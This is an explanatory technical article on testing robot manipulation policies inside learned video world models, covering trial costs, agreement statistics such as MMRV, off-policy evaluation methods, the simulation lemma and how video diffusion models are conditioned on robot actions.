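# Testing robot policies inside learned world models and generated video

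## What does it mean to test a robot inside a generated video?

Evaluation in a world model estimates how well a robot would do a task without moving the robot. A neural network trained on video receives the movements that the robot's control program commands and generates the camera images that would plausibly follow. The control program then responds to those images as it would to real ones. When the video ends, a person or another program marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Interest in the method has grown quickly since about 2024. Groups at Google DeepMind, the Chinese company GigaAI and the appliance maker Midea have built such systems, mostly for robot arms that sort, stack and pack things on a table.

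Roboticists call a robot's control program a *policy*. It turns camera images, and usually an instruction, into motor commands. Many of the policies in this literature are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a well-known open VLA with seven billion parameters. The network takes one image and one sentence and outputs seven numbers: how far to move the gripper along three axes, how far to turn it about each axis, and how far to open or close it. The network is built on a language model, so its developers divided the range of each number into 256 steps and trained the network to output a step as though it were a word.

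### What a real trial costs

Running a policy on the robot remains the most trustworthy way to test it, but it takes a lot of labour. Somebody has to set out the objects, stand by in case the arm hits something, decide whether the attempt succeeded, and put everything back. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA with its rivals took more than 2,500 *real trials* (attempts at a task by a physical robot) across four robot set-ups and three institutions. These required more than 100 hours of human work, or about two and a half minutes per trial. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same labour per trial for its manual baseline at NVIDIA, with four hours of active work per 100 trials at a pace of 14.8 trials an hour.

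Comparing two policies on a real robot takes many trials. Suppose one policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference), a tester needs close to 390 trials of each. At about two and a half minutes per trial, that is about 31 hours of work for one comparison on one task. A development team would like to make that comparison for every saved version of its network, called a *checkpoint*, over dozens of tasks, but few teams can run anywhere near that many trials. At the REAL-I Challenge, a contest at the 2026 ICRA robotics conference, each team had only a few tries a day on the real robot, according to *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), and an exhaustive comparison of checkpoints was impractical.

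Real trials also can't be repeated exactly because, as Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, nobody can restore a physical scene to precisely the same state. One of their policies, which folds a shirt with two robot arms, succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four fixed starting layouts. After a reorganisation of the lab, the same policy failed all eight attempts from the same four layouts. They suspected that something in the surroundings had changed. A real success rate is therefore an estimate made under one particular set of conditions, and using it to evaluate a world model carries its uncertainty into the evaluation.

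Physical testing can also be done without most of its human labour. Zhou and colleagues trained one network to put the objects back after each attempt and another to score the result, and ran about 500 trials a day with roughly three calls for human help. Sandhu and colleagues avoid resets by having a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) invent each new task from the objects as the last attempt left them. They report 23 trials an hour and five minutes of human work per 100 trials. Saving labour is therefore a weaker argument for world models now than the OpenVLA figure suggests. But both systems still need a robot and real objects for every situation they test, and the first covers five tasks in three scenes. A world model needs real recordings for its training and, after that, only a starting image. This matters most for scenes that nobody wants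 to stage. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the example of broken glass on a floor.

### One attempt, step by step

Here, a *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next observations from past observations and the robot's actions. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Robotic Video World Models*, that physics simulators are also world models in the broad sense. A video world model learns its dynamics from recordings, whereas a physics simulator computes motion from simplified equations, needs a hand-made model of every object, and has trouble with soft objects such as cloth.

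The policy and the world model take turns. Policies typically output a short burst of movements at a time, an *action chunk*, so the turn-taking goes chunk by chunk. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, write out both halves. Stripped of engineering detail, they are

$$A_t = \{a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H}\} = \pi(x_t, s_t, g)$$

$$\hat{x}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{x}_{t+H} \sim W(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t},\, A_t,\, g)$$

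The policy π takes the current camera images x, the robot's joint readings s and the instruction g, and outputs a chunk A of H actions. The world model W takes the images so far, the chunk and the instruction, and outputs the next images. The sign ∼ means W draws a sample, so the same start and actions can produce different videos.

In the Gemini Robotics Team's system, for example, the robot is an ALOHA 2, a pair of arms over a table, with one camera above, one at the side and one on each wrist.

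1. The tester takes one real image from each of the four cameras, say of some grapes and a grey lunch box, and an instruction to put the grapes into one of the compartments.
2. The policy receives the images and the instruction and outputs one second of movement, at 50 commands a second.
3. The world model (Google's video generator Veo 2, with further training on robot recordings) receives the images and the arm positions that the chunk commands. It generates the next frames for all four cameras together, tiled into a single picture to keep the views consistent.
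4. The newest generated frames go back to the policy in place of camera images, the policy outputs its next chunk, and the exchange continues until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and scores it as a success or a failure.

The finished video is a *generated rollout*. The *judge*, which can be a person or a vision-language model, scores it. The world model and judge together make up the *evaluator*. The Gemini team tested eight versions of a policy this way, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each version's predicted *success rate* is the share of its rollouts judged successful.

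After the first round, most of the policy's input is generated by the world model. In *PiL-World*, the world model also conditions on a memory of recent frames, which are real at the start and generated from then on. The joint readings need a substitute too, since there is no physical arm to measure. Ma, Su and colleagues use the last command. For example, if the policy ordered the elbow to 40 degrees, the elbow is taken to be at 40 degrees in the next round. This is reasonable for an arm moving through free air, but a real arm pressing down on a table would stop short of its command, and its joint readings would show that. Longer tasks take more rounds. In *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a complete attempt chains together 20 to 30 generated segments, each starting where the previous one ended.

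To test such an evaluator, researchers run the same policy twice from the same starting image and instruction, once in the world model and once in a *reference environment*, which is normally the real robot but in some studies is a physics simulator. Ma, Su and colleagues ran this comparison on 154 short subtasks of sorting cubes, stacking bowls and stacking blocks. Researchers have to keep the test scenes out of the world model's training data, or the model could score well by reproducing a recording.

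The steps above describe a *closed loop*, in which the policy reacts to the generated images. In an *open loop*, the world model plays out a fixed list of actions. If a gripper closes a centimetre short of a cup in an open loop, the remaining actions run anyway and the gripper lifts nothing. In a closed loop, the policy receives an image of the cup still on the table, and it may try again or go on to "pour" from an empty hand. Either response is evidence of how good the policy is, and an open loop can't show it.

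Open-loop tests take few resources to run and have sensible uses, such as checking generated frames against a recording of the same actions. Another version uses no world model. Testers show the policy recorded images and measure how far its actions differ from the human demonstrator's. One team at the REAL-I Challenge picked its checkpoints this way. *How to Better Train VLAs* reports that the measure helped detect overfitting but does not capture how small errors compound, what happens on contact, or whether the policy can recover.

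Good open-loop prediction doesn't guarantee a good closed loop either. On block stacking, the PiL-World model and an earlier world model, Ctrl-World, produced single-step images of almost equal quality: their distances from the real images were 0.121 and 0.128 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. In closed loop they came apart. The real robot succeeded in 50 per cent of the block-stacking attempts, PiL-World predicted 33 per cent and Ctrl-World 5 per cent. (Ma, Su and colleagues ran the rival model themselves, so the size of that gap deserves some caution.)

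### Three things a score could be for

People want different things from a predicted success rate, and the demands on the world model rise steeply from one use to the next.

The least demanding use is ranking policies. A developer deciding which of ten checkpoints to keep can tolerate predicted success rates that are all 20 points off, as long as the best policy still ranks first. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a physics-based test called SIMPLER, explicitly states that its goal is to preserve relative performance rather than copy real behaviour exactly.

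Predicting a policy's success rate is harder than ranking policies. Someone deciding whether a robot is fit for a packing line needs to know whether it succeeds 95 per cent of the time or 70. Correct success rates also give the correct ranking, but policies can be ranked correctly even when their predicted rates are wrong. The Gemini Robotics Team found that its evaluator ranked the eight policies accurately but predicted success rates lower than the real ones.

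Predicting how a policy fails is even harder. Two policies can each fail half the time, one because it drops things and the other because it reaches for the wrong object, and they need different fixes. An evaluator can predict the 50 per cent failure rate correctly and still show the wrong kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark built to look for this problem, found that some world models with stronger correlations on outcomes still misrepresented which failures occurred or when they occurred.

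An evaluator that reproduced every failure correctly would also get the success rates and the ranking of policies right. Real evaluators are imperfect, but one with biased success rates can still reveal useful failures. When the Gemini team asked their best policy to put an unfamiliar pink brush into a bowl, the generated video showed the arm moving toward a banana instead. Many of the policy's generated failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind, which suggests what data to collect next, even if the estimated success rate is wrong.

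### Putting a number on agreement

Most papers in this field report two or three statistics that measure how well predicted success rates agree with real ones. For N policies, let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy i, $S_i$ the rate the evaluator predicts, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ their averages over the N policies.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs lie on a straight line:

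$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}$$

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, adding a constant to every prediction or halving them all leaves r unchanged. An evaluator that underestimates every policy by exactly 30 points still has an r of 1.

The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. With no ties it reduces to

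$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy i's real rank and its predicted rank. It ignores everything except the order.

Li, Hsu and colleagues found both wanting. Pearson's r punishes an evaluator that gets the order right along a curve instead of a line, and it swings wildly when the policies are all about equally good. Spearman's ρ treats every swap of neighbours alike, whether the two policies differ by one point or by fifty. Their replacement is the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each pair of policies, define the violation as

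$$V(i,j) = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if } (S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and then average the worst violation of each policy:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \max_j V(i,j)$$

A swap costs as much as the two policies really differ, so mixing up two near-equals costs almost nothing. Zero is best.

Three invented policies show how the statistics behave.

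| Policy | Real rate | Predicted rate | Error | Real rank | Predicted rank | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

The real rates average 0.567 and the predicted rates average 0.333. The numerator of the Pearson correlation is 0.0533 and the denominator is 0.0636, so r = 0.84. The rank differences are 0, 1 and −1, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The predictions swap only B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.067.

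Every prediction is too low, by 0.1 to 0.3, and a developer using them to choose between B and C would pick the wrong one, even though a correlation of 0.84 and an MMRV of 0.067 look respectable. A paper has to report the error directly to show that the predictions are too low. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robot policies, reports the *mean bias error*, the average of $S_i - R_i$, which is −0.23 in this example.

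If the predictions are instead 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the evaluator ranks B ahead of A. Spearman's ρ is still 0.5, because this is again one swap of neighbours. But the MMRV triples to 0.2, because A is actually 30 points better than B. Li, Hsu and colleagues intended MMRV to penalise a swap more when the real gap is larger.

A low MMRV means little unless the spread in the policies' success rates is reported with it, because no violation can exceed the gap between the best policy and the worst. With these three policies, even an evaluator that reversed the order would get only 0.37, and one that gave all three the same score would get 0.23. If a study's policies all succeed between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, the MMRV cannot rise above 0.1, however bad the evaluator is.

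Pearson's r needs similar care. With only three policies, it tells us little. Even if the predictions were unrelated to reality, a correlation of at least 0.84, positive or negative, would occur by chance more than a third of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. Many papers get more points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a simulator benchmark for policies that learn partly from human demonstrations, computes r over 16 pairs of method and task. Pooling makes r less noisy, but an evaluator can then get a high r just by predicting which tasks are harder, even if it misorders the policies within each task. The benchmark also reports MMRV for individual tasks, which guards against this problem.

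The real success rates are also noisy, but all of these formulas treat them as exact. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a careful study by the standards of the field, each real success rate comes from at most nine tasks with five trials each. With 45 trials per policy, a policy that truly succeeds 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time will come out in the wrong order about one time in six. If that happened to B and C, the table would show a rank violation for an evaluator that had ranked them correctly.

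## How was a policy's success estimated without running it before video models?

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, faced this problem long before models could generate convincing video. They call it *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well a policy would do from data that other policies collected. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) lists choosing adverts, suggesting medical treatments and planning a student's curriculum as cases where trying out a bad policy is costly or dangerous. A robot lab is in a similar position when it has thousands of recorded attempts by human operators and older policies, plus a new policy that it would rather not run several hundred times.

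In this theory, a task is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s and the policy picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the policy receives a reward r. A policy's *value* is its average total reward over many attempts, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ just below 1. The success rate is the value when there is no discount and the reward is 1 at the last step if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The *behaviour policy* π₀ collected the recordings, and the *target policy* π₁ is the one to evaluate.

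### Reweighting the recordings

*Importance sampling* works from the recorded attempts alone. If the target policy would have been twice as likely as the behaviour policy to act as it did in some attempt, that attempt counts double, and if it would have been a tenth as likely, the attempt counts a tenth. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate from one attempt of H steps as

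$$V_{\text{IS}} = \rho_{1:H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t, \qquad \rho_{1:H} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and average it over all the attempts. The probabilities of the world's own moves cancel, because they are the same under both policies. So nobody needs a model of the physics, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

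A single estimate can still be far off, because the weight is a product with one factor per step. Suppose each step offers two actions and the behaviour policy picks either with probability 0.5. If the target policy picks the first with probability 0.6, each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 30 steps the weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 2.2, so averaging the weights of about 220 recordings gives a standard error of 0.1. If the target policy picks the first action with probability 0.9, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2, the variance is about 2.8 million, and the same precision requires about 280 million recordings. A typical recording then has a weight of about 0.0000002, so the estimate depends on a few recordings with very large weights. Jiang and Li note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018)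 named this problem the curse of horizon.

Several methods partly address this problem. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, which can help when rewards arrive during the attempt. It doesn't help when a task is scored once at the end, because the formula is then the same as the original. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, even in general, the step-wise version does not always have lower variance when attempts have finite length. Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. With a single recording, the weight cancels out and the estimate is just the behaviour policy's own result. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes weighting single steps by how often each policy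 would visit them, which avoids the long product but requires estimating those visiting rates.

Importance sampling also requires that the behaviour policy had some chance of doing whatever the target policy would do, and that this chance is known. Most robot data meets neither condition. A person steering an arm leaves no record of the probability of each movement, and many policies always output the same command for the same input. Researchers can train a network to imitate the recorded behaviour and use its probabilities, and they can treat a deterministic policy as if it had a little random noise. But if that noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the recorded command differs from the policy's own by 0.05 in one number, the command's probability density is about four millionths of its peak. As a result, even when two policies both pick up the cup, data from one can get almost no weight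 in an estimate of the other's success.

### Correcting a model with the recordings

The obvious alternative is to fit a model to the recordings and ask it how the new policy would do. Its estimates vary little from one data set to the next, but they may be wrong in a way that no amount of averaging removes. Jiang and Li's *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. For a task of one step it is

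$$V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\,\bigl(r - \hat R(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat R(s,a)$ is the model's predicted reward for the recorded action, $\hat V(s)$ is its predicted reward for the target policy, and ρ is the importance ratio. The estimator starts with $\hat V(s)$ and corrects it by adding the difference between the recorded reward and $\hat R(s,a)$, weighted by ρ.

Take the two actions again, with the target policy picking the first 90 per cent of the time, and say the first action really succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the second 30. The target policy's true success rate is 0.84. Plain importance sampling scores a recording 1.8 if the first action succeeded, 0.2 if the second did, and 0 for any failure, with a variance of 0.76. With an accurate model, the doubly robust scores are 1.02 and 0.98 for the successes and −0.78 and 0.78 for the failures, and the variance is 0.15. So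 a fifth of the recordings give the same precision. If the model is wrong, the scores still average 0.84, but they scatter more. (Statisticians use the same idea of a cheap prediction with a correction from real data in prediction-powered inference, which can correct a world model's scores.)

For longer tasks, Jiang and Li apply the correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

$$V_{\text{DR}}^{H+1-t} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\bigl(r_t + \gamma V_{\text{DR}}^{H-t} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

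where $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's estimate of the total reward still to come after action $a_t$. Setting the model's predictions to zero gives back step-wise importance sampling. The ratios still multiply, though, so if the world itself is random the variance can be large even with a perfect $\hat Q$. The estimate also stays unbiased only if the target policy did not learn from the recordings that the estimator uses. A robot team that trains on everything it has would have to hold some recordings back.

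Thomas and Brunskill argued that when the aim is a small error, an estimator should be allowed some bias if this reduces its variance enough, because the mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. They introduced a weighted version of the doubly robust estimator and a method called MAGIC, which blends it with a purely model-based estimate in the proportion that seems to minimise the error. In their simulations, MAGIC's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

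### Learning the score directly

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE), which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proposed, avoids importance weights altogether. It trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the total reward that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and the target policy takes over from there. Each recorded step supplies a training target,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s', \pi_1(s')\bigr)$$

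where s′ is the recorded next state and $\pi_1(s')$ is what the target policy would do there. Repeating the update passes information about the final reward back towards the start of the task. The value of the policy is then the average of Q over the starting states.

FQE copes better with long tasks, but it has drawbacks. The network must predict rewards for actions that may not appear in the recordings, and its errors feed into the next round of targets. Each new policy needs its own training run. FQE also outputs only a number, with no robot attempt to watch, so it can't show a tester how a policy fails.

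### Rolling the policy out in a learned model

The remaining method is the direct predecessor of the video evaluators. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021) describes rollouts that each begin from a state in the data. The policy chooses an action, the next state and reward are sampled from a learned *dynamics model*, and this repeats for H steps. The policy's estimated value is the total reward per rollout, averaged over many rollouts. This is the closed loop of the previous section, but the state is a list of numbers (joint angles, speeds, positions) instead of camera images. The same trained model can evaluate any number of policies.

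Jiang and Li distrusted this model-based approach. Every model relies on some assumption about the form of the physics, and if that assumption is wrong, you generally can't tell from the recordings how far it has shifted the estimate. Theory can be used to bound the error in the estimate, given how wrong the model is at each step.

The classic result is the *simulation lemma* of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They call a model an α-approximation if every transition probability and every average reward in it is within α of the true one. In the discounted case, the lemma guarantees that every policy's value in the model is within ε of its true value, provided that α is at most of the order of

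$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter and G_max the largest possible return. Because the lemma covers every policy at once, a good enough model is good enough for policies nobody has trained yet. The N makes it useless for pictures, however: a black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten already has about 10³⁰ possible states.

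A simpler version fits a task scored 0 or 1 at the end. Suppose that, whatever the situation and the action, the model's next step differs from what would really happen with probability at most e. Start the real robot and the model from the same scene, and let the policy make the same random choices in both. The two attempts stay identical through all H steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. The scores can differ only if the attempts part somewhere, so

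$$|S - R| \le 1 - (1-e)^H$$

for predicted success rate S and real success rate R.

| Steps H | e = 0.001 | e = 0.01 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Thirty steps is a realistic length, since GigaWorld-1 chains 20 to 30 generated segments for one complete attempt. To guarantee that the estimated success rate is within five percentage points of the real one over 30 steps, the model can err in at most about one step in 585.

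The error in a model's predicted success rate can be as large as the share of rollouts that depart from reality. If a gripper must hold an object for 30 steps and has a 1 per cent chance of dropping it at each step, its real success rate is 74 per cent. A model that never generates a drop predicts 100 per cent, an error of 26 percentage points. An error this large requires every wrong step to change the outcome, the policy never to recover, and all the errors to push the success rate in the same direction. Usually at least one of these conditions fails. If 26 per cent of rollouts depart from reality, and those rollouts succeed 40 per cent of the time in the model but would succeed 50 per cent of the time in reality, the predicted success rate is only 2.6 percentage points too low.

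A modern form of the lemma, in lecture slides by Jamieson, makes this more exact:

$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat P)\,V^\pi$$

P and $\hat P$ are the real and modelled transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and the inverse adds up the steps the policy takes inside the model. The one-step error P − $\hat P$ appears only multiplied by $V^\pi$, the policy's true expected return from each state. A misplaced shadow therefore doesn't affect the estimate if the robot would do equally well either way, but generating a cup inside the gripper when it is really beside it can cause a large error. General bounds that don't account for this can be very loose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the lemma's original bound becomes vacuous at the large discount factors common in reinforcement learning, and derives the tightest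 possible version.

### Which methods could rank policies?

It was unclear from theory how the methods compare on hard tasks, so Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) introduced a common test called DOPE in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. Each task comes with a fixed set of recordings and between 10 and 96 policies of varying quality. A method must estimate each policy's value from the recordings alone. The true values come from running every policy for at least 1,000 episodes, which is possible because all the tasks are physics simulations. Running that many episodes removes most of the noise that affects comparisons with real robots.

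DOPE scores the estimates by their absolute error, by their Spearman rank correlation with the true values, and by *regret*. If a tester ran the five policies with the highest estimates for real and kept the best one, regret@5 measures how much worse that policy would be than the best in the whole set. It is 0 if the best policy was among the five and 1 if the tester ended up with the worst policy of all.

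The benchmark has an easier and a harder half. In the easier half, which draws on a collection called RL Unplugged, simulated bodies face nine tasks, such as swinging up a pole, swimming, walking or inserting a peg. The recordings come from the whole course of training of other programs, successes and failures alike, and the policies under test learned from those same recordings, so they mostly stay in familiar territory. In the harder half, which draws on a collection called D4RL, the recordings may come from a random policy, an expert or a person, and the policies learned separately. The medians over tasks are:

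| Method | Rank correlation, easier half | Regret@5, easier half | Rank correlation, harder half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, autoregressive | 0.90 | 0.04 | not reported |
| FQE, squared-error version | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| FQE, distributional version | 0.69 | 0.11 | not reported |
| Learned dynamics, feedforward | 0.64 | 0.24 | not reported |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| VPM (step weights) | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
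| DICE (step weights) | −0.11 | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

On the easier half, rolling policies out in a good learned model ranked them most accurately, and importance sampling was worse than guessing. On the harder half, no method with results reached a median rank correlation of 0.3, and there are no results for the learned models. So the best evidence for rolling policies out in a learned model, the approach video evaluators inherited, comes from policies that resemble their data.

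Results were also inconsistent on two of the tasks closest to robot work, in which a simulated arm inserts a ball or a peg. The autoregressive model's rank correlation was −0.33 on the ball and 0.47 on the peg. Both versions of FQE did well on the ball but had negative correlations on the peg. Only VPM had a positive correlation on both, and it was close to useless overall. When the autoregressive model did badly, it gave all the policies similar values, whereas the distributional version of FQE badly overestimated poor policies. These errors call for different precautions, because similar values are easier to recognize as uninformative.

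Importance sampling may work somewhat better than its place in the table suggests. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that DOPE had to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities from the recordings, and that the step-wise and doubly robust estimates are more accurate when the true probabilities are known. An online shop can log those probabilities, but a robot lab using human demonstrations has to estimate them.

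The two learned models in the table differ by a small change that Zhang and colleagues introduced. The usual feedforward model predicts all the numbers in the next state at once and treats their uncertainties as independent. The autoregressive model predicts them one at a time, conditioning each on those before it. If an object might slip from a gripper, the object's height and the gripper's opening have to agree, but a model that draws them independently can place the object in midair while the gripper is empty. The autoregressive model fitted held-out data better on every task, even when it was smaller than the feedforward model.

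Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a model that predicts recorded data better also evaluates policies better. They trained 96 models on each of four tasks and compared each model's fit on held-out data with how well its value estimates tracked the true ones. Among models with a good fit, a better fit generally meant better evaluation. Among models with a poor fit, it meant little. (Zhang and all six co-authors also worked on DOPE, whose learned models follow the same set-up, so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other.)

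This line of work continues alongside the video evaluators. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) compares a learned model with DOPE's baselines using DOPE's metrics. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates whole trajectories with a diffusion model, a network that produces data by gradually removing noise.

### From lists of numbers to camera images

Compounding error carried over to video almost unchanged: PiL-World and Ctrl-World nearly matched on single-step images but came apart in closed loop.

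So did the problem of policies that leave the data. Developers can measure e on recordings they have held back, but that measures it only in situations like the recorded ones. A new policy that approaches the cup from the other side, or knocks it over, takes the model to places where nobody has checked it. The bound above needs e to hold there too. (Methods for training policies inside learned models, such as MOPO and MOReL, respond by making the model pessimistic wherever it is unsure.)

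DOPE's easier tasks describe the world in 5 to 67 numbers, including speeds, whereas video models work from camera images. A single image omits speeds, an object's weight and friction, and anything hidden behind the arm. The theory assumes that the current state determines the probabilities of the next one, but the current image doesn't contain enough information to do that. Giving the model several past frames supplies the speeds but not weight or friction.

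Pretraining changed as well. The networks of Zhang and colleagues had three or four layers and learned each task from scratch, from 40,000 to 3 million recorded steps. Veo 2 had learned from video in general before it saw a robot recording, so it has some basis for generating an object that no robot in its data ever touched. That ought to lower e outside the recordings. Developers of video evaluators can't determine by how much from the lemma or the recordings, so they check on the real robot.

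The older data sets include a reward for every step, which the dynamics model learns to predict. Robot videos normally have no reward labels, so a video evaluator needs a separate judge, which adds its own errors. If the judge scores a finished video wrongly with probability at most j, the worst-case error becomes $1 - (1-e)^H(1-j)$. With 30 steps, e = 0.01 and j = 0.05, it rises from 0.26 to 0.30.

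## How does a video model become a simulator that a robot can act in?

An ordinary video generator takes a sentence, and perhaps a picture, and returns a finished clip, so a robot policy has no chance to act. Developers usually turn a pretrained video model into a simulator by training it further on robot recordings, adding an input for actions, extending it to several cameras, giving it a memory of earlier frames, and generating video in short chunks.

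### The model underneath

Most of these systems start from a diffusion model. An autoencoder (a network that compresses images and restores them) first shrinks each frame to a small grid of numbers. The training program then mixes noise into those numbers, and the network learns to remove it. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, use a version called rectified flow, in which a frame x and a sample of random noise ε combine as

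$$x_t = t\,\varepsilon + (1-t)\,x$$

The noise level t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network v learns to estimate ε − x, the direction from the frame towards the noise. To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and moves the other way in steps of size Δ:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\,v(x_t, t)$$

Suppose one number in the grid is 0.2 in the clean frame and its noise is 1.0. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.6. The correct estimate of ε − x is 0.8, so a step of 0.25 lowers the mixture to 0.4, its exact value at t = 0.25. With perfect estimates, one large step would be enough. Real estimates are poor at high noise levels, because many different clean frames could produce the same noisy frame, so some systems take as many as 50 steps. Each step runs the full network, so the number of steps largely determines the speed.

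The amount of robot data that developers add to the pretrained model varies widely. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Video Diffusion, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on DROID, a public collection of 95,599 recorded attempts with one type of arm in 564 scenes. About 19,000 of those attempts are failures, which give the model examples of what happens when a grasp misses. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used about 6,486 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,400 recorded attempts and adapted a 14-billion-parameter model by training small additions to its weights.

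*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model for each task, from about 600 episodes that one person can record in six hours. The mug-grasping model takes up only 176 MB. But each new task needs new recordings and about 18 hours of training on one GPU.

### Feeding in the actions

A pretrained video model has inputs for text and images but none for motor commands. Robot policies also output different kinds of commands, such as gripper movements or the speed of each joint. Guo and colleagues wanted to test published policies that output joint speeds, but their world model takes the gripper's position and orientation (its *pose*). They trained a small adapter network on DROID to predict the joint angles the arm would reach after each command, then computed the gripper's pose from those angles and the arm's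 geometry. There are several ways to feed the converted action into the video model.

To illustrate how Veo 2 follows the commanded poses, the Gemini Robotics Team renders them over the generated frames. Rendering turns a pose into a drawing of the arm in the picture. A network that takes such a drawing as input doesn't have to learn where a set of joint angles puts the gripper on screen. But making the drawing requires knowing where each camera is and how the arm's parts fit together, and both differ between robots.

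Policy2Vec, a method from Li, Zhu and colleagues, represents the action with a vector of the policy's internal values, copied just before the policy's final part turns them into commands. It resizes this vector with a projection layer, scales it by a learned weight, and adds it to the embedding of the written instruction in the video model, Wan 2.1. Predicted success rates correlated positively with real ones under Policy2Vec and negatively under two other ways of encoding the actions.

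A weakness of Policy2Vec is that the internal vector can carry traces of which policy produced it, and the video model trains on vectors from the policies under test. The model could learn that one policy's attempts usually succeed and generate videos that show success for that policy whatever the arm does. Li, Zhu and colleagues count it as a strength that the vectors differ between effective and ineffective policies, but this difference should worry a tester who wants to know what the movements themselves would achieve.

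Jeon and colleagues use *cross-attention*, which lets each patch of an image draw information from a separate set of inputs. A two-layer network encodes the gripper's poses, and each frame draws on its own poses. Their autoencoder compresses four video frames into one, so each compressed frame gets four poses of seven numbers. Guo and colleagues match actions to frames in the same way. When they removed this matching, the LPIPS distance from the real images rose from 0.091 to 0.109 on the fixed cameras and from 0.252 to 0.375 on the wrist camera. The effect is larger on the wrist camera because its whole picture moves with the hand.

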